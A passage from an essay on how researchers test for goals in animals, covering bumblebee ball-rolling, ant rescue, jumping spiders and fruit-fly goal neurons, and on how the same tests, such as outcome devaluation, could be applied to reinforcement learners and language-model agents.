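Loukola later gave bumblebees a version of Köhler's problem, with a ball in place of the box and a blue ring in place of the banana. The study, led by Akshaye Bhambore, appeared in *Science* in June 2026. Prisco describes a round arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, in which bees could walk but not fly. The blue ring, which the researchers called a flower, lay on the floor and held sugar. Bees drank from it with a small foam ball nearby, and so learned that blue meant sugar and that the ball was harmless. Later, the ball covered the flower, and the bees pushed the ball off to drink.

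For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling above one of four pits in the floor. A bee could not reach it from the floor, but if she rolled the ball into the right pit, she could climb up and touch the ring. Each bee had one test of at most 15 minutes, so she could not have improved through repeated rewards for the full solution. Bhambore and colleagues' *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) lists two comparison groups, one that had learned about the flower but not the ball and one that had learned about neither.

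The researchers then made the flower harder to see. They put a barrier with a small opening between the ball and the flower. In another test they used several barriers, so the ball had to pass through a series of compartments. Finally, they gave bees two compartments, neither visible from where the ball started. These bees had earlier seen the flower above one of the two.

| Test | Bees that succeeded | What to compare it with |
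|---|---|---|
| Flower in view, four pits | About 75% | Much lower success in both comparison groups |
| One barrier | 16 of 22 (73%) | No comparison group in the published data |
| Three barriers | No reliable difference from the comparison group | Bees tested with no flower |
| Two hidden compartments | 23 of 30 (77%) | 50% if each bee made one blind choice |

News reports have mixed up these figures. Kovac gives 16 of 22 as the result for the basic task, but Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* and the Ars Technica report *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) both report it for the single barrier. For the first test, the reports give only a proportion, "nearly 75 percent" or "almost three-quarters", and not the number of bees. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and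 elephants*, says about 80 percent solved a test with a hidden flower. The closest match is the 23 of 30 in the last row.

Reports also differ about the comparison groups in the first test. Prisco says these groups could not solve the problem. Ars Technica says only that they did much worse, and Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* says they were less likely to succeed.

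Loukola had expected 15 to 20 per cent of the bees to succeed and told Courthouse News that the high rate surprised him. The result could mean that bees are cleverer than he thought, or that the task is easier, which it might be for several reasons.

### What the bees already knew

Bhambore says in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But the description that accompanies the data lists a training stage in which the ball covered the flower and bees "displaced the ball to access reward". These bees had already moved a ball and then found sugar, though they had never moved a ball under a flower and climbed it.

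That experience matters because trainers use the same method. Scientific American's *Forget The Flea Circus, Bees Can Do All The Tricks* explains that bees learn their feats in many small steps, and gives a ball covering the sugar as an example. A bee that has learned to push balls when she wants sugar will push one in the test too.

Training of this kind can't explain where the ball went, because the bee moved it away from the flower in training and had to bring it to the flower in the test. If she had only repeated the trained push, she should have done no better than chance at finding the right pit. The training could still have raised her success by making her push the ball more often.

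The comparison groups don't separate these effects. Bees that had met only the flower had less reason to touch the ball, and some may have been afraid of it, since Loukola says bees need to get used to a new object. Ars Technica reports that the fully trained bees made more attempts. A better comparison group would be bees that had lived with a ball and learned to like blue flowers but had never found sugar by moving the ball. If they did as well as the fully trained group, the earlier reward would not explain that group's success.

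Loukola also points out that the bees, workers only a few weeks old, had no experience with tasks of this kind. This is easier to ensure with such bees, because a researcher can control nearly everything that happens to them, whereas a language model's training data may include the puzzle.

### Luck and a liking for balls

Bees also roll balls for no reward. In 2022, Galpayage Dona and colleagues found that bumblebees turned off a clear path to their food to roll wooden balls, some of them repeatedly. "Bumblebees, they love rolling balls," Loukola told NPR, and he accepted that a bee in the first test might have solved the problem by chance while playing.

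In a small arena, a bee could often succeed by chance. Suppose she rolls the ball aimlessly, it settles in one of the four pits at random, and she can roll it out again. The probability that at least one of five placements is under the flower is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76 per cent. Five aimless placements in 15 minutes would therefore match the success rate in the first test. The real bees may have needed fewer placements, and the researchers recorded the number of moves to check this.

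The University of Oulu reports that successful bees moved in a more directed way than unsuccessful ones. But a bee whose ball happens to go straight to the right pit looks both successful and directed, so the two groups would differ somewhat even if all the bees were playing. It would be more useful to compare the trained bees' movements with those of trained bees that had no flower to aim for.

The single-barrier test is better evidence against luck. The ball had to go through a small opening and then into the pit beneath the flower. Random rolling should have got it there less often, yet the bees succeeded about as often as in the open arena. However, a bee that got the ball near the opening might have glimpsed the flower beyond it, which would have helped.

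The researchers added more barriers to remove that help, and they compared the trained bees with bees that had no flower in the arena. This test was the best chance to distinguish rolling a ball to a flower from rolling a ball for fun. If the trained bees were aiming for the flower, they should have brought the ball to the last compartment more often than the comparison bees did. Ars Technica reports no significant difference between the two groups.

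Some bees rolled the ball with no reward present, which Courthouse News treats as a further sign that immediate reward was not driving them. That is true, but bees that like balls would also roll them without a reward. The sources also describe the comparison bees differently. Ars Technica calls them untrained, while the researchers' description mentions only the missing flower. If both descriptions are right, these bees moved the ball about as well as the others with neither training nor a target.

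A lack of difference can also come from a small sample or a test that is too hard for all the bees. It doesn't show that the trained bees in the other tests were playing, but it means the three-barrier test cannot support the claim in the university's statement that the experiments ruled out play.

### Two hidden compartments

Only the last experiment made each bee choose between a right place and a wrong one, both out of sight. The result looks decisive, because if each of the 30 bees had chosen once at random, the probability of 23 or more correct choices would have been about 0.3 per cent.

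But Ars Technica adds that only 16 of the 23 successful bees moved the ball to the right compartment first. A bee that tries one side and then the other will always succeed in the end, so first placements are a fairer measure of whether the bees knew where to go. Another seven bees never succeeded, and the description of the data defines failure as moving the ball into the wrong compartment. If all seven did that, 16 of the 30 bees were right first time and 14 were wrong. Bees choosing at random would do at least that well 43 per cent of the time.

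Two other readings are more favorable to the bees. If the bees in the seven failures never put the ball in either compartment, the first placements were 16 correct to 7 wrong, and chance would produce a split at least that good about one time in 20. If the bees in the seven late successes only started towards the wrong side and turned back before the ball went in, the split was 23 to 7 after all. The researchers have published frame-by-frame tracking of the bees and the ball, so anyone can count the first placements directly.

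Even a perfect score would not show how the bees knew which compartment to use. The data include which compartment each bee last inspected before she moved the ball. A bee could walk round, see the flower, go back for the ball and take it to the flower. She would need to remember the flower's location only during that trip, not since training.

Chittka, who was not involved in the study, told Prisco that the behavior was like noticing a dead light bulb, going to another room for a ladder and bringing it back to the right spot. A person who did this would have a goal whether the memory was a minute or a day old. So inspection weakens the evidence for long-term memory more than the evidence for a goal.

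### Taking the ball along

A bee could get a ball under a flower and climb onto the ball without expecting it to give her extra height. Suppose she likes to roll balls and also wants to return to a blue ring she has just seen. If she heads for the ring without letting go of the ball, the ball will end up near the ring. When she stretches towards the blue and finds a ball beneath it, she climbs up.

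Under this explanation, the bee has a target, much as an ant heading home does, but no plan for using the ball. It predicts that she would bring an object that is useless as a step, such as a flat disc that rolls easily on its edge. She might also bring the ball to a flower on the floor that she could reach without it. A bee that wanted the ball for its height would do neither. Bhambore told Scientific American that the team wants to find out whether bees can pick a useful object over useless ones.

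Another test would be to let the bees drink their fill of sugar beforehand (outcome devaluation). Bees that move the ball to get sugar should then move it less, while bees that roll balls for fun would have no reason to. A full bee may be less active in general, so the researchers would also need to measure how much she rolls a ball when there is no flower.

Some bees that counted as failures may have understood the problem best. Bhambore told Kovac that a very few ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower that way. They pursued the same end by different means, which meets James's criterion. But a bee drawn to blue could also reach that spot by walking up the wall, and the researchers did not report these cases in the paper.

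James Nieh, a biologist in San Diego who was not involved, told Prisco that bees can keep in mind where an unseen target is and move an object with that target in view. The results do not yet support a stronger claim. Loukola goes further and says that the bees needed to "kind of understand the physics of the task", but nobody has yet tested them with an object that doesn't behave as physics would predict. According to Ars Technica, the researchers say that further experiments should test how well bees grasp cause and effect.

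### A box that bees could not open alone

Bridges and colleagues' experiment makes it less likely that bees plan freely. They built a puzzle box that took two steps to open and gave no reward for the first. Bees could learn from a trained demonstrator how to open it but did not work it out by themselves. Rolling a ball into a pit is also an unrewarded first step, yet about three-quarters of Bhambore's bees managed it within 15 minutes.

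If bees could generally work out which unrewarded step would get them what they want, they should have been able to open the box. The box may have required more force or a movement that bees find difficult, and Bhambore's bees had already encountered the parts of their problem. But a liking for balls would also explain why bees solved one problem and not the other. A bee that enjoys the first step will do it even if it doesn't know that the step leads to a reward, and nothing suggests that bees enjoy opening boxes.

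Solving a new problem may also depend on how variable an individual's behaviour is. In *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) timed how long foraging bumblebees took to reach the nectar in artificial flowers of unfamiliar shapes, and compared these times with how each bee had foraged on simple flowers. Bees with stricter routines innovated less. A bee that tries more things is more likely to find one that works, even if she wants the result no more than her nestmates do. Researchers who count solutions without counting attempts will therefore overstate how much the best solvers understand.

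### Ants that bite the snare

Researchers can test for new means without training the insects first. In 2009, Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied an ant of the species *Cataglyphis cursor* to a piece of paper with nylon thread and partly buried her in sand, which hid the thread. They then let five of her nestmates approach. The nestmates dug, pulled at her legs and carried sand away until the thread was exposed, and then bit the thread.

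Ants that live in sand must sometimes dig one another out, and a chemical distress call might trigger digging and pulling as fixed responses. Such a call less easily explains why the rescuers bit a nylon thread, which ants would not normally encounter. The researchers argued that the rescuers recognised what was holding the victim.

The researchers also changed the victim. The ants ignored an empty snare and did not rescue an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a prey insect or a nestmate chilled until she stopped moving. So the thread did not trigger the biting on its own, even when it held a motionless nestmate. The ants rescued only a struggling nestmate, which is as consistent with responding to a distress call as with wanting to free her.

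A local rule could also lead an ant to the thread. She might bite any foreign object that touches a nestmate in distress, and the thread would be the only such object left once the sand was gone. To test this, a researcher could lay a second thread loosely across the victim, touching but not holding her. An ant following the rule should bite both threads equally. An ant trying to free the victim should concentrate on the tight one, provided she can feel the difference.

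### Spiders that choose a detour in advance

With the ball, a bee can try one place after another, but in a 1997 experiment Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson made jumping spiders commit to a route early. The spiders were of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders. Each spider was put on a raised platform from which it could see two walkways and a lure that looked like prey. Only one walkway led to the lure, because the other had a gap. To reach either, the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure.

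The spiders chose the complete walkway more often than the broken one, even when they had to pass the start of the broken one to reach it. Perceptual feedback could not have steered them along the floor, because they could not see the lure from there. Trial and error could not explain their success either, because only their first choice counted. The design also has a clear chance level, which is hard to work out for a bee rolling a ball among four pits.

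*Portia* often takes detours when it hunts, so natural selection could have shaped how it chooses them. Later work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggested how a spider might choose a route without imagining the whole journey. Before leaving, the spider looks along the walkways, and a gap in a walkway interrupts its gaze. If it then heads for the walkway it could scan without a break, it would usually choose correctly.

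This rule would make the choice easy, but the spider would still have to remember the result while it crossed the floor. It might be remembering the prey's position, the walkway to take, or just a direction to set off in. All three would send it to the same walkway, so its choice cannot show which one it remembers.

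## The view that the goal must be found in the brain

Some neuroscientists think behaviour alone will always leave a gap like the one in the *Portia* experiment, so they look for the goal in the brain. In Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, Gaby Maimon describes fruit flies that walk in one direction for metres at a time. A fly might do this only because nothing makes it turn. Maimon's group suspected flies have "an internal goal direction" and set out to prove it.

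Showing that a goal is in the brain takes three steps. First, researchers must find brain activity that corresponds to where the animal is trying to go, rather than where it is facing. Second, they must change that activity and see whether the animal pursues the new goal, because activity that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. Third, they must show that the activity is not simply the command to turn. Bedau's marble fails at the first step, since no part of it corresponds to the bottom of the bowl. A thermostat passes all three. Its dial is separate from both the thermometer and the boiler switch, and turning the dial changes the temperature at which the boiler stops. Engineers call the value on the dial a set point.

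Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly (*Drosophila*) brain, and they can make chosen types of nerve cell glow when active or make them fire in response to light.

### Telling the goal from the heading

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place on a floating foam ball, which turned under their feet as they walked. A screen around each fly showed a single blue bar that moved as the fly turned, much as the sun would for a fly in the open. In this setup, flies often choose a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

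The fly's compass consists of EPG neurons. The active ones form a single patch, or bump, whose position changes as the fly turns. FC2 neurons also form a bump, which moves from side to side across a structure called the fan-shaped body. While the fly walks straight, both bumps stay fairly still, so either could represent its heading or its goal.

To separate the two, the researchers made the bar jump 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, as if the fly had been turned. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. The fly then usually turned back to its old heading. These results come from 14 jumps in five flies for the compass cells and 17 jumps in seven flies for the FC2 cells. The researchers kept only 7 per cent of all jumps, partly because they required that the fly clearly return to its earlier heading. Selecting trials by their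 outcome can mislead, but the results were much the same when they dropped that requirement and used 59 per cent of jumps.

This was not yet proof of a goal, because the researchers had inferred each fly's goal from the direction it had been walking. If the FC2 cells kept a slow average of recent headings, their bump of activity would also have stayed in place for two seconds.

### Moving the goal

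The researchers then moved the FC2 bump themselves. They gave the FC2 cells a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them at one of two places, separated by about half the width of the fan-shaped body. Since the full width corresponds to a full circle, the two places should correspond to nearly opposite headings. The laser alternated between the two places, staying on for 30 seconds each time, with a one-minute break before switching.

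The 16 flies tested switched between two headings that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees the researchers had predicted from the exact places they stimulated. A match this good would occur by chance less than twice in a thousand experiments (P = 0.0015). Ten control flies without the protein received the same laser light and did not switch in this way (P = 0.93). If the FC2 cells had only recorded where the fly had been heading, activating them should not have sent it somewhere new.

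Activating the same place led different flies to walk in different directions relative to the bar. That makes sense if the goal is set relative to the fly's compass, because each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar. Flies that started further from the new heading took longer to reach it, and flies that had been standing still were slower or less likely to turn. The goal cells therefore act more by influencing a walking fly than by forcing a movement.

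### From a goal to a turn

A fly facing east needs to turn left to go north, but a fly facing west needs to turn right. To steer, the brain therefore has to compare the goal with the current heading. The compass and goal cells both connect to 24 PFL3 neurons, half of which promote left turns and half right turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate of each PFL3 cell as

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*₀))

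Here *H* is the fly's heading, *G* is its goal, and *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the heading and goal to which that cell responds most. The number *d* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input, estimated at 0.63. The function *f* stays near zero for weak input and rises as the input gets stronger. The model explained 95 per cent of the variation in average firing rates, but only about 30 per cent of the variation from moment to moment.

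The two sides of the brain receive the heading signal with opposite offsets. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, put these at 67.5 degrees each way. Let *e* be the angle from the fly's heading to its goal, counted as positive when the goal is to the right. If the two inputs are equally strong and *f* squares their sum, the total activity on each side is proportional to

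right = 1 + cos(*e* − 67.5°)

left = 1 + cos(*e* + 67.5°)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 sin 67.5° × sin *e*, or about 1.85 sin *e*. The fly turns right when the result is positive and left when it is negative. Without the squaring, the cells would only add their inputs, the peaks and troughs would cancel out across the population, and both sides would always be equally active.

Suppose that a fly's goal is 80 degrees clockwise from north.

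| Fly's heading | Where the goal is | Right | Left | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 60° to the right | 1.99 | 0.39 | 1.60 | Fast right turn |
| 70° | 10° to the right | 1.54 | 1.22 | 0.32 | Slow right turn |
| 80° | Straight ahead | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | No turn |
| 90° | 10° to the left | 1.22 | 1.54 | −0.32 | Slow left turn |
| 260° | Directly behind | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | No turn |

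In the last row, a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn, a flaw engineers know from motors built on the same principle. Yet Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turned at least as fast after a 180-degree jump as after a 90-degree one. They traced this to another type of cell, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When they activated these cells, the fly slowed down or stepped backwards and turned, often in an unpredictable direction. After a slight turn either way, the two sides are no longer equal and the PFL3 cells can steer the fly towards its goal.

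Recordings from 23 flies showed the predicted pattern, in which the difference between right and left roughly followed a sine curve. Mussells Pires and colleagues also activated the PFL3 cells on one side for two seconds at a time, and the flies turned to that side in about 92 per cent of trials. Activating the goal cells instead made the fly turn whichever way brought it to the new heading and then hold that heading, so the goal signal is separate from the steering command.

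The PFL3 cells connect directly to a neuron called DNa02, which carries steering signals out of the brain. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), DNa02 also receives steering signals from the fly's senses of smell and temperature. Observing a turn would therefore not be enough to show whether it came from a goal or from a present stimulus.

### A reflex and a goal in the same fly

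Mussells Pires and colleagues used flies' tendency to turn into the wind to compare responding to a present stimulus with pursuing a remembered direction. They blew air at a fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar. Then they stopped the air and made the bar jump 180 degrees, so a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way. Normal flies usually turned round and resumed the direction that had been upwind. Some did this for all six wind directions tested.

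Flies with silenced compass cells still turned into the wind while it blew, but they did not return to that direction after the wind stopped. A fly does not need a compass to turn into a wind it can feel, because it can turn left whenever the air comes from the left. To find the same direction in still air, the fly has to compare its heading with something it has stored.

The evidence from silencing the steering cells is weaker. The researchers could silence only about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells, and the flies with silenced cells held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than the control flies. The model predicted a loss of about this size, but some of the comparisons could easily have been due to chance.

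### Following a smell

Walking at a fixed angle to a blue bar is an odd thing for a fly to do, so it matters whether the same cells guide behaviour that leads to food. Researchers had usually explained how insects follow an odour plume as two reflexes, surging upwind when they smell the odour and zigzagging across the wind when they lose it. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by having flies walk in darkness through a virtual corridor of cider vinegar vapour.

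The flies followed one edge of the corridor. They stayed in the odour for about five seconds at a time, walked out into clean air, and came back, sometimes after wandering hundreds of millimetres away. Their return paths were more direct than random searching would produce. In one test, the corridor ran at 45 degrees to the wind, and the researchers removed the odour while the flies were outside it. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the odour, although this was not upwind.

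In six flies, the goal cells' activity shifted to the direction of the odour's edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing these cells made the flies worse at returning to the odour. Inside the odour, though, the goal cells' activity matched the current heading, and Siliciano and colleagues acknowledge that the fly may leave the corridor by a reflexive surge upwind. A single fly may therefore alternate between a reflex and a remembered heading every few seconds, in which case neither label would fit all of its plume-following.

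### Ants, butterflies and bees

The desert ants that matched remembered views may also use a separate goal heading. A familiar view could trigger a left or right turn directly, or it could set a compass direction for the ant to follow. Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues distinguished the two in *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026) by fixing ants on a ball in the middle of their familiar route. The ants faced north, with home to the east, and all six turned right, towards home.

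The researchers then blocked the sun and used a mirror to make it appear on the opposite side of the sky. The view of the ground had not changed, so an ant responding directly to it should have kept turning right. But if the view had set a goal of "east", the ant's compass would now show it facing south, with east on its left. Within a second, all six ants were turning left.

In another experiment, the researchers shifted the sun's apparent position by 135 degrees while 29 ants walked freely along their route. The ants veered off, corrected themselves and meandered before walking straight again. For a comparison group of 26 ants, the researchers blocked the sun but reflected a sunless patch of sky, and these ants showed no such disruption. A computer model based on the insect compass circuit behaved similarly, because its old and new goal headings competed until the old one faded. The experiments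 support a goal heading that is separate from the command to turn. But Wystrach and colleagues did not record from the ants' brains, so the goal heading's location there is an inference from the model and from other insects.

Researchers have found cells in monarch butterflies that seem to represent a goal, but they have not shown that these cells steer the animal. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi recorded from neurons in tethered butterflies flying at a steady angle to a virtual sun (*Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, 2023). Some neurons changed their activity when the researchers reset the butterfly's goal direction, but not when a disturbance to its compass changed only its heading. For bees, Patel and colleagues point to 15 to 20 cells on each side of the bumblebee brain whose anatomy would suit them to storing routes, though anatomy alone can't show what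 they store.

### Whether the fly wants to get there

The laser experiment shows that a fly has a set point, separable from its heading and its steering, that affects where it goes. No reflex chain has such a part, but a thermostat does, and Westeinde and colleagues compare the fly's circuit to a standard device for keeping a machine pointed at a target. A psychologist of learning would ask what the fly expects to find in the direction it is heading, and whether it wants that. There was nothing to find in the arena with the blue bar, and the flies followed whatever direction the laser gave them.

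These experiments also don't show how the fly chooses a goal, a question that the neuroscientist Daniel Turner-Evans raises in The Scientist's *A Neural Circuit That Helps Flies Stay on Course*. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the goal may be stored in the strength of the connections to the FC2 cells rather than in the cells themselves, because they sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged.

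In this circuit, the value of an outcome could affect which direction becomes the goal or how hard the fly steers towards it. Westeinde and colleagues found signs that how hard flies steer varies. Flies corrected some jumps of the scene and ignored others, and the PFL2 and PFL3 cells responded more strongly when a fly that had been walking steadily corrected its course. They suggest that the brain might strengthen these signals when a remembered goal is valuable, but they did not vary the value of any outcome.

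Outcome devaluation could test both possibilities. A researcher could teach hungry flies that one direction leads to sugar, let them eat their fill, and then record from the goal cells in a test without sugar. If the bump no longer settled on the sugar's direction, appetite would be affecting the choice of goal. If the bump still settled there but the fly steered less firmly, appetite would be affecting the later stages. If the bump settled there and the fly steered as firmly as before, the fly would be acting out of habit even though its brain held a goal heading.

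## Running the same experiments on AI systems

An experiment like the one proposed for the fly's goal cells is easier to control in software. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly. They can then change one copy and leave the other alone, so any reliable difference between the two must come from the change. Researchers can also switch off a program's learning during a test, which is hard to do in a rat. But learning programs and language models both choose partly at random, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each copy.

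This section uses two imaginary systems as examples. The first is a reinforcement learner that moves around a grid, where it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a food square. The second is a language-model agent whose task is to download sales figures, convert the file to another format, add up the figures and upload the total.

### Steps, starting places and means

To undo a finished step, the researcher relocks the door and puts the key back, or deletes the converted file between two of the agent's actions. A learner following a blind chain of actions would walk into the locked door. The office agent would probably do better, because its next command would return a missing-file error, which could trigger the conversion step again. That recovery would be no more impressive than that of the simulated wasp with a rule for each visible problem. A harder test is to leave the file in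 place but remove half the figures, so that nothing triggers an error. The agent should have a fair chance to notice the change, for instance because the file's size appears in a listing that it reads anyway.

Changing the starting place is a weak test if the learner has practised from many places. In a grid of 100 squares, a learner can store the best move for each square and reach the food from anywhere by habit. The test therefore has to use a start the learner never practised from. That start must also be no harder than the usual one, or the learner may fail for lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) rearranges grids in ways that keep the task equally difficult.

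The routes a model is trained on also affect how it navigates. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small language models on routes through grids. Models trained on random walks developed something like a map, while models trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on the list of directions so far. A system that has only seen efficient routes may therefore have the most trouble with a new starting point. For the office agent, that could be an unfamiliar folder or a job that another copy has left half done.

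The researcher removes the usual means by blocking the corridor the learner normally takes, or by withdrawing the agent's conversion tool, and leaves a longer way of doing the same thing. An office agent that stops and asks for help may only be obeying an instruction not to improvise, so its instructions should say that other methods are allowed. The researcher can also let the learner discover the barrier outside its usual journey. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated detour task in which the learner is placed beside a new barrier several times and then returned to the start. A learner that plans should then take the detour without walking up to the barrier first.

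Suppose the office agent has learned that refreshing a page brings new orders to process. To break the link between act and outcome, the researcher then makes orders appear more often when the agent leaves the page alone. For the grid learner, food could appear more often when it stays still. For comparison, an identical copy gets the same number of rewards but still has to act for them. Schulz used pairs of copies like this in an earlier experiment on a small language model.

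The table lists these tests and outcome devaluation. Most of the results in the last column count as evidence only if the system has shown that it could have behaved differently.

| Change | Comparison runs | Measure | Result that counts against a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a finished step | Undo it, then restore it before the next action | The next action, and which steps the system repeats | Carries on or starts again from the beginning, though it can redo the step when asked |
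| Change the start | A practised start at the same distance | Success, and moves beyond the shortest route | Makes its practised moves although they lead elsewhere |
| Devalue the outcome elsewhere | The same exposure to the outcome at its old value | The first choice, with learning switched off | Chooses the spoiled outcome as often as before |
| Break the link between act and outcome | The same number of rewards, still earned by acting | How often the system acts | Keeps acting at the old rate after finding that rewards come without it |
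| Remove the usual means | Remove something the system doesn't use | What it tries next, and how many attempts it makes | Repeats the old action, though it can use the alternative when asked |

In the third and fourth rows, persistence is evidence only against goal-directed action in the narrow sense, because a feedback controller with a fixed target would also persist.

### Devaluing food A

A reinforcement learner receives a number as reward instead of food. Before a devaluation test, the researcher therefore has to give it outcomes it can recognise, such as a blue square and a red one, and attach a reward to each. Otherwise there is no outcome to devalue separately from the action.

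Suppose going left leads to food A, which gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to food B, which gives 0.5. After training, the researcher puts the learner directly on food A several times, without letting it choose an arm, and gives it a reward of −1 each time. The researcher then returns the learner to the start, where it has to choose between left and right.

After each attempt, a model-free learner moves the value it has stored for that action part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

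new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

Here *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Training has brought the stored values close to 1 for left and 0.5 for right. The learner did not go left while the food was losing its value, so the stored value for left has not changed. It compares 1 with 0.5 and goes left, towards food that is now worth −1.

A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each result is worth. At the start, it works out that left leads to A, which is worth −1, and right leads to B, which is worth 0.5. So it goes right on the first trial, even though it has never had a bad experience from going left.

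The first choice, switching off learning for the test, matters because the model-free learner would otherwise soon learn to prefer right. With a learning rate of 0.1, three visits to the spoiled food would lower its value for left from 1 to 0.46, just below its value for right. Even in an extinction test, seven visits without any reward would lower the value for left to 0.48.

A standard version of this experiment is the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes an improved form with two end points, one giving a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. After the learner has practised from starting points all over the environment, the reward at the better end point drops to 1. The learner then trains only in a small zone around that end point, and it cannot leave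 the zone without ending the trial. Finally, the researchers test it from starting points all over the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses the same set-up and stresses that the learner gets no signal that the task has changed.

The LoCA test has safeguards against the capability confound. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the test, requires a learner to master the original task before being tested on how it adapts. Wan and colleagues also suggest a final phase in which the learner practises the changed task, starting from points all over the environment. If it still does badly, it may be unable to learn the new task, or its designers may have made it learn less over time.

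The score can be misleading, though. In one of Wan and colleagues' simulations, a model-free learner outscored two model-based ones after the change because it kept walking to the spoiled end point and collecting a reward of 1, while the model-based learners mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing. Researchers therefore need to record where a learner goes as well as how much reward it collects. The same simulation shows that a learner can have a model and still fail, for example because it updates its values only for the places it is visiting.

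A system with both kinds of learning may pass a devaluation test at one stage of training and fail it at another. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) models an animal that can use quick stored values or slower planning. The animal plans only when better information is likely to be worth more than the rewards it would miss while planning. If it usually earns 0.2 units of reward a second and planning takes two seconds, planning has to be worth more than 0.4 units. As practice makes the stored values more certain, planning is worth less, so the simulated animal stops responding to devaluation. A language-model agent might show a similar pattern if researchers varied how much it could reason before acting, so they should test it with more than one limit on reasoning.

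### Passing without planning

A learner can pass the devaluation test without predicting what each step will lead to. One way is to store a successor representation, a table of how much time the learner can expect to spend in each future state from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. It keeps the value of each state separately. Russek and colleagues write the value of a state *s* as

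*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *w*(*s*′)

where *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected future time in state *s*′ and *w*(*s*′) is the reward there. When a reward changes, the learner can change one *w* and get new values for every state at once, as *Reward Bases* explains. In the example, it has stored that left ends at A and right ends at B. Once A is worth −1, it goes right, exactly as the model-based learner does.

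To separate the two, the researcher can change which food each arm leads to while keeping the value of each food the same. Suppose the left arm leads through room 1 to food A, and the right arm leads through room 2 to food B, with A worth 1 and B worth 0.5 as before. The researcher swaps the foods, then places the learner directly in room 1, where it finds B, and then in room 2, where it finds A, without letting it travel there from the start. For simplicity, the table ignores any discount for later rewards.

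| Learner | After A falls to −1 | After the rooms' foods are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left (1 against 0.5) | Left (1 against 0.5) |
| Successor representation | Right (−1 against 0.5) | Left (1 against 0.5) |
| Model-based | Right (−1 against 0.5) | Right (0.5 against 1) |

Right is the better choice in both tests. The successor learner fails after the swap because it has updated its predictions for the two rooms but not for the start. It would have to travel through the rooms again to correct its predictions for the start. The model-based learner combines two facts, that left leads to room 1 and that room 1 now leads to B.

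Older research mostly changed rewards, and *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a successor representation could explain those results as easily as planning could. In a later test on people, described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the last parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and had to choose between the two opening images. Nobody has given the insects in the earlier sections a test like this, so the mealworms that avoided the apple arm may have stored only where each arm leads.

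Replay can hide the difference between learners. Some programs go over stored experiences between trials, and a few rounds of this can update the values stored for the start to reflect a food's new value. Even a learner that chooses by stored values then chooses correctly. Researchers can switch replay off between the change in the food's value and the test, or run the test both with and without replay.

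The other way to pass is to have learned separate values for each action when hungry and when full. Suppose a model-free learner receives a hunger signal along with its view of the maze, and practises in both states. Going left earns 1 when it is hungry and −1 when it is full of food A, because more of A is then unpleasant. Going right earns 0.5 in both states. If the researcher fills the learner up on A away from the maze, the signal changes and the learner goes right on the first trial, even though it has stored nothing about what lies at the end of either arm.

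Natural selection could have given an insect a similar switch, since its ancestors foraged both hungry and full. Mizunami's model of the cricket, in which the octopamine neurons are inactive once the animal has drunk its fill, works in much the same way. To rule out such a switch, researchers need to spoil the outcome in a way that neither training nor evolution has linked to the choice. They could keep hunger constant and make food A harmful for the first time. A learner that has only a hunger switch would then go left.

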